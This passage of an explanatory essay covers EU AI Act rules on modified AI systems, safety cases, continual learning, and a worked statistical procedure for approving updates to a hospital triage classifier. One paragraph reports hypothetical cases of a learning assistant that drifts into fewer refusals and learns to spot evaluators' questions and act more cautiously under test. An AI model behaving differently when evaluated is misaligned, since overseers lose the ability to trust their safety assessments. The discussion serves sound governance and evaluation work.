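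Official guidance on modifications is also late. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes draft guidelines from May 2026, but they concern which systems are high-risk. In June, Schnurr wrote that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

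Several common cases therefore have no clear answer yet. Schnurr gives examples from a system that ranks job applicants, including routine retraining that slightly shifts performance between demographic groups, a customer lowering the cutoff for the shortlist through the normal settings, and a supplier replacing the underlying language model. For now, Schnurr suggests learning from EU guidance on medical-device software, which has a flowchart and examples of significant and insignificant changes.

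### What the modification rule can miss

An update to one AI system can cause harm by making another, unchanged system less reliable. Schnurr imagines a hospital with AI systems from several companies. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a ward monitor uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The company that makes the risk model recalibrates it as planned, making it more accurate for elderly patients. By itself, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward monitor's maker tested the monitor with the old risk scores, so its alarms may now be less reliable. To catch this, the hospital would have to test the whole chain after an update to any part of it.

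A system can also fail without any update. In March 2020, the pandemic changed what people bought, and this cut the accuracy of the system that the grocery service Instacart used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products from 93% to 61%. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how an assessment can expire. The definition of substantial modification requires a change to the AI system, so it doesn't cover a frozen triage classifier that fails during an outbreak. The provider has to find such failures through monitoring after the sale, which the Act also requires. The 26 experts whom Brecker and colleagues interviewed in 2022 saw a need for continuous assessment but thought it possible only to a limited extent.

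The Act also lacks a test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. Ferrario points out that the Act leaves this to laws on particular products, and that there may be no rule for systems outside those laws. Even the EU's medical device law, which lets a maker use clinical data from an "equivalent" device, applies to whole products and relies on loose terms such as "similar". If a company sold one AI system under two names and there was an accident with one, the authorities would have no clear basis for extending a recall to the other.

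Ferrario's proposed audit checks whether two systems have the same intended purpose, commitments and measured performance at the time in question. If any check fails, test results for one system don't carry over to the other. The twelve hospitals that license the triage classifier need something like this before they pool their patient data. Matching hashes of the weights, settings and code would show that all the hospitals run the same version. The hospitals would still need data from each site to know whether the classifier works equally well for their different patients.

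### Safety cases for changing systems

A *safety case* is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides safety cases into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect the two. This structure lets reviewers combine proofs, statistics and documents in one decision.

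For systems that keep changing, Lee and colleagues propose a "continuous-evolution" pattern. The main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update. The developer supports it in four ways:

- a formal procedure for making changes and rolling them back
- a comparison with the previous version that finds no statistically significant decline
- performance figures that stay within limits declared in advance
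- a record showing who checked and approved the new safety case

Each piece of evidence has a date and a link to the version it concerns, so reviewers can see which parts of the argument an update has made obsolete.

The comparison in this pattern is too weak, because finding no significant decline is not evidence that there is none. The developer should have to show that any decline is smaller than a stated tolerance, as Lee and colleagues themselves require when a new system replaces an existing one. The declared limits must also stay fixed, or small losses could still add up.

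Lee and colleagues also label each argument by its type of reasoning. Arguments that a system stays below a risk threshold are statistical, for instance, while arguments from technical controls are deductive. In one deductive example, a system can't send sensitive data outside because it has no external network access, which engineers can check. In another, a system poses no unacceptable risks because it follows the company's safety framework and no system that follows the framework poses such risks. This conclusion also follows from its premises, but the second premise assumes most of what a reviewer wants to know.

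Whether a system passes a test can depend heavily on the acceptance limit. In a case study, an Australian research team tested an AI system that replaces one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI system and 3.0% with two humans. The acceptance limit was 5%, so a process noticeably less consistent than the human one could also have passed.

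### Systems that learn in use

Linking evidence to versions assumes that separate versions exist. If a system's weights change with every conversation, as in continual learning, its safety case can go out of date without anyone releasing an update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives two examples besides the coding assistant that gradually stops refusing requests. The assistant could learn to exploit software flaws from security researchers' legitimate discussions, so that an earlier finding of limited hacking ability no longer holds. It could also learn to recognise evaluators' formal, systematic questions and behave more cautiously when it gets them.

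Continuous testing is only a partial remedy, because the system may learn from the tests too. The Oxford group suggests logging what a system learns, separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safe behaviour, and requiring a new evaluation when the system moves too far from the tested version. The group acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. The last one needs a good measure of distance, since a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. For small networks, a certified region of weights solves this, but nobody can yet compute a useful one for a frontier language model.

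A simpler option for a hospital is to have the provider let a copy of the classifier learn in the background and submit a frozen snapshot from time to time. The system then adapts more slowly, but every version that affects patients has passed the gate.

Freezing a frontier model's weights does not solve the problem, because evaluators may be unable to tell whether even a fixed version is safe. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report, in which the company judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. METR agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it had little confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

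An approval on these grounds is hard to carry over to a more capable version, because the main reason for thinking the risk low becomes weaker. If developers find nothing wrong using the same methods, that is weak evidence of safety, since those methods might also miss problems in a dangerous model. To approve a much more capable version with the same confidence, developers would need better detection methods or safeguards that work even if the model is misaligned.

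### A decision on one triage update

The triage hospital is in a better position, because its staff can count the urgent patients the classifier misses. Suppose all twelve hospitals run the same version, each see 20 urgent patients a day, and pool their results. In two weeks they have results for 3,360 urgent patients. The provider may retrain as often as it likes, but it submits one frozen candidate at a time. The hospitals run the candidate and the baseline silently alongside the version in use, so nobody's treatment depends on the candidate yet.

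Before the trial begins, the hospital writes down its acceptance criteria. The candidate counts as the approved system if it has the baseline's function and commitments and its miss rate is within 0.5 percentage points of the baseline's. It counts as safe if it misses at most 2% of urgent patients and obeys the severity rule.

| Claim | Required support | If support is missing | How a mistake would show |
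|---|---|---|---|
| The package changes only permitted parts | Proof: hashes and a comparison of the files | Keep the predecessor | The installed files don't match the record |
| Function and commitments are the baseline's, and the change is in the plan | Documents that a person has read | Reassess | An auditor finds a use or a change that the assessment didn't cover |
| A higher severity score never lowers priority | Proof: w₁ ≥ 0 | Keep the predecessor | One patient gets sicker and loses a high priority |
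| The miss rate is at most 2% | Statistics: at most 51 misses among 3,360 patients | Keep the predecessor | Misses build up over weeks |
| The miss rate is within 0.5 points of the baseline's | Statistics: the 90% interval lies inside the tolerance | Reassess | The gap is outside the tolerance in a later, larger sample |

The figure of 51 comes from a total error budget of 5%, of which the first candidate's test gets 2.5%. A version with a true miss rate of 2% or more has at most a 2.5% chance of missing so few. Wrongly calling two versions the same is less dangerous, so the hospital gives the test for sameness a separate error budget of 10%, with 5% for the first candidate. Later candidates get smaller shares, so their tests will need more patients.

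Suppose the candidate passes the file, document and severity checks. It misses 38 of the 3,360 patients (1.13%), well below the limit of 51. The baseline misses 35, including 15 that the candidate catches, while 18 of the candidate's misses are new. The candidate's miss rate is 0.09 percentage points higher than the baseline's, with a 90% interval from −0.19 to +0.37, which is within the tolerance. The candidate therefore passes as both safe and the same system.

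The pooled result could still hide a problem at one hospital. If the candidate missed at most one of this hospital's 280 patients, the hospital can be 95% confident that its local miss rate is below 2%, and it can *accept* the update with only routine reviews. But a version with a true miss rate of 1% would meet that standard only 23% of the time, so the usual outcome will be to *accept with monitoring*, with a rule for withdrawing the version if it performs badly.

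For example, staff could withdraw it after any week with six or more misses among about 140 urgent patients. If the true miss rate is 1%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in six years. If the rate jumped to 5%, there would be a 71% chance of triggering the rule in the first week. A rise to 3% would trigger it in only about one week in four, so staff should also track total misses over several months.

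The hospital should ask for the system to be *reassessed* if the provider has changed the system's purpose or commitments, gone outside the plan, or failed to show that the miss rate is close enough to the baseline's. Meanwhile, the predecessor stays in use if it still meets the safety requirement. Even an improvement can lead to reassessment, because a candidate that misses 0.2% of patients when the baseline misses 1% is safer but no longer the same system under the hospital's criterion. A provider that expects such gains can include them in the plan.

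For every candidate, including those it turns down, the hospital records:

- hashes of the candidate, predecessor and baseline, including their settings
- the versions of the specification, the checker and the change plan
- the result of each proof, and the dates, hospitals and patient counts behind each statistic
- how much of each error budget the test used and how much is left
- the decision, the reasons, who made it and when somebody must review it

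Staff also need to hear about changes that affect how they should use the classifier. Ferrario and Hatherley recommend setting thresholds for when to notify them, because a notice about every small change would overload people, and a doctor in an emergency has no time to read technical documents. A nurse might need to know that the new version gives more patients over 70 a high priority, but not that its average score has moved by 0.001.

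If the monitoring rule triggers, or somebody finds a patient for whom the severity rule fails, the hospital *rolls back* to the predecessor and checks its hash. The predecessor may have become unsafe too, so the hospital should keep running it silently after replacing it. If the predecessor also misses too many patients, nurses set priorities without the classifier until a safe version is ready.
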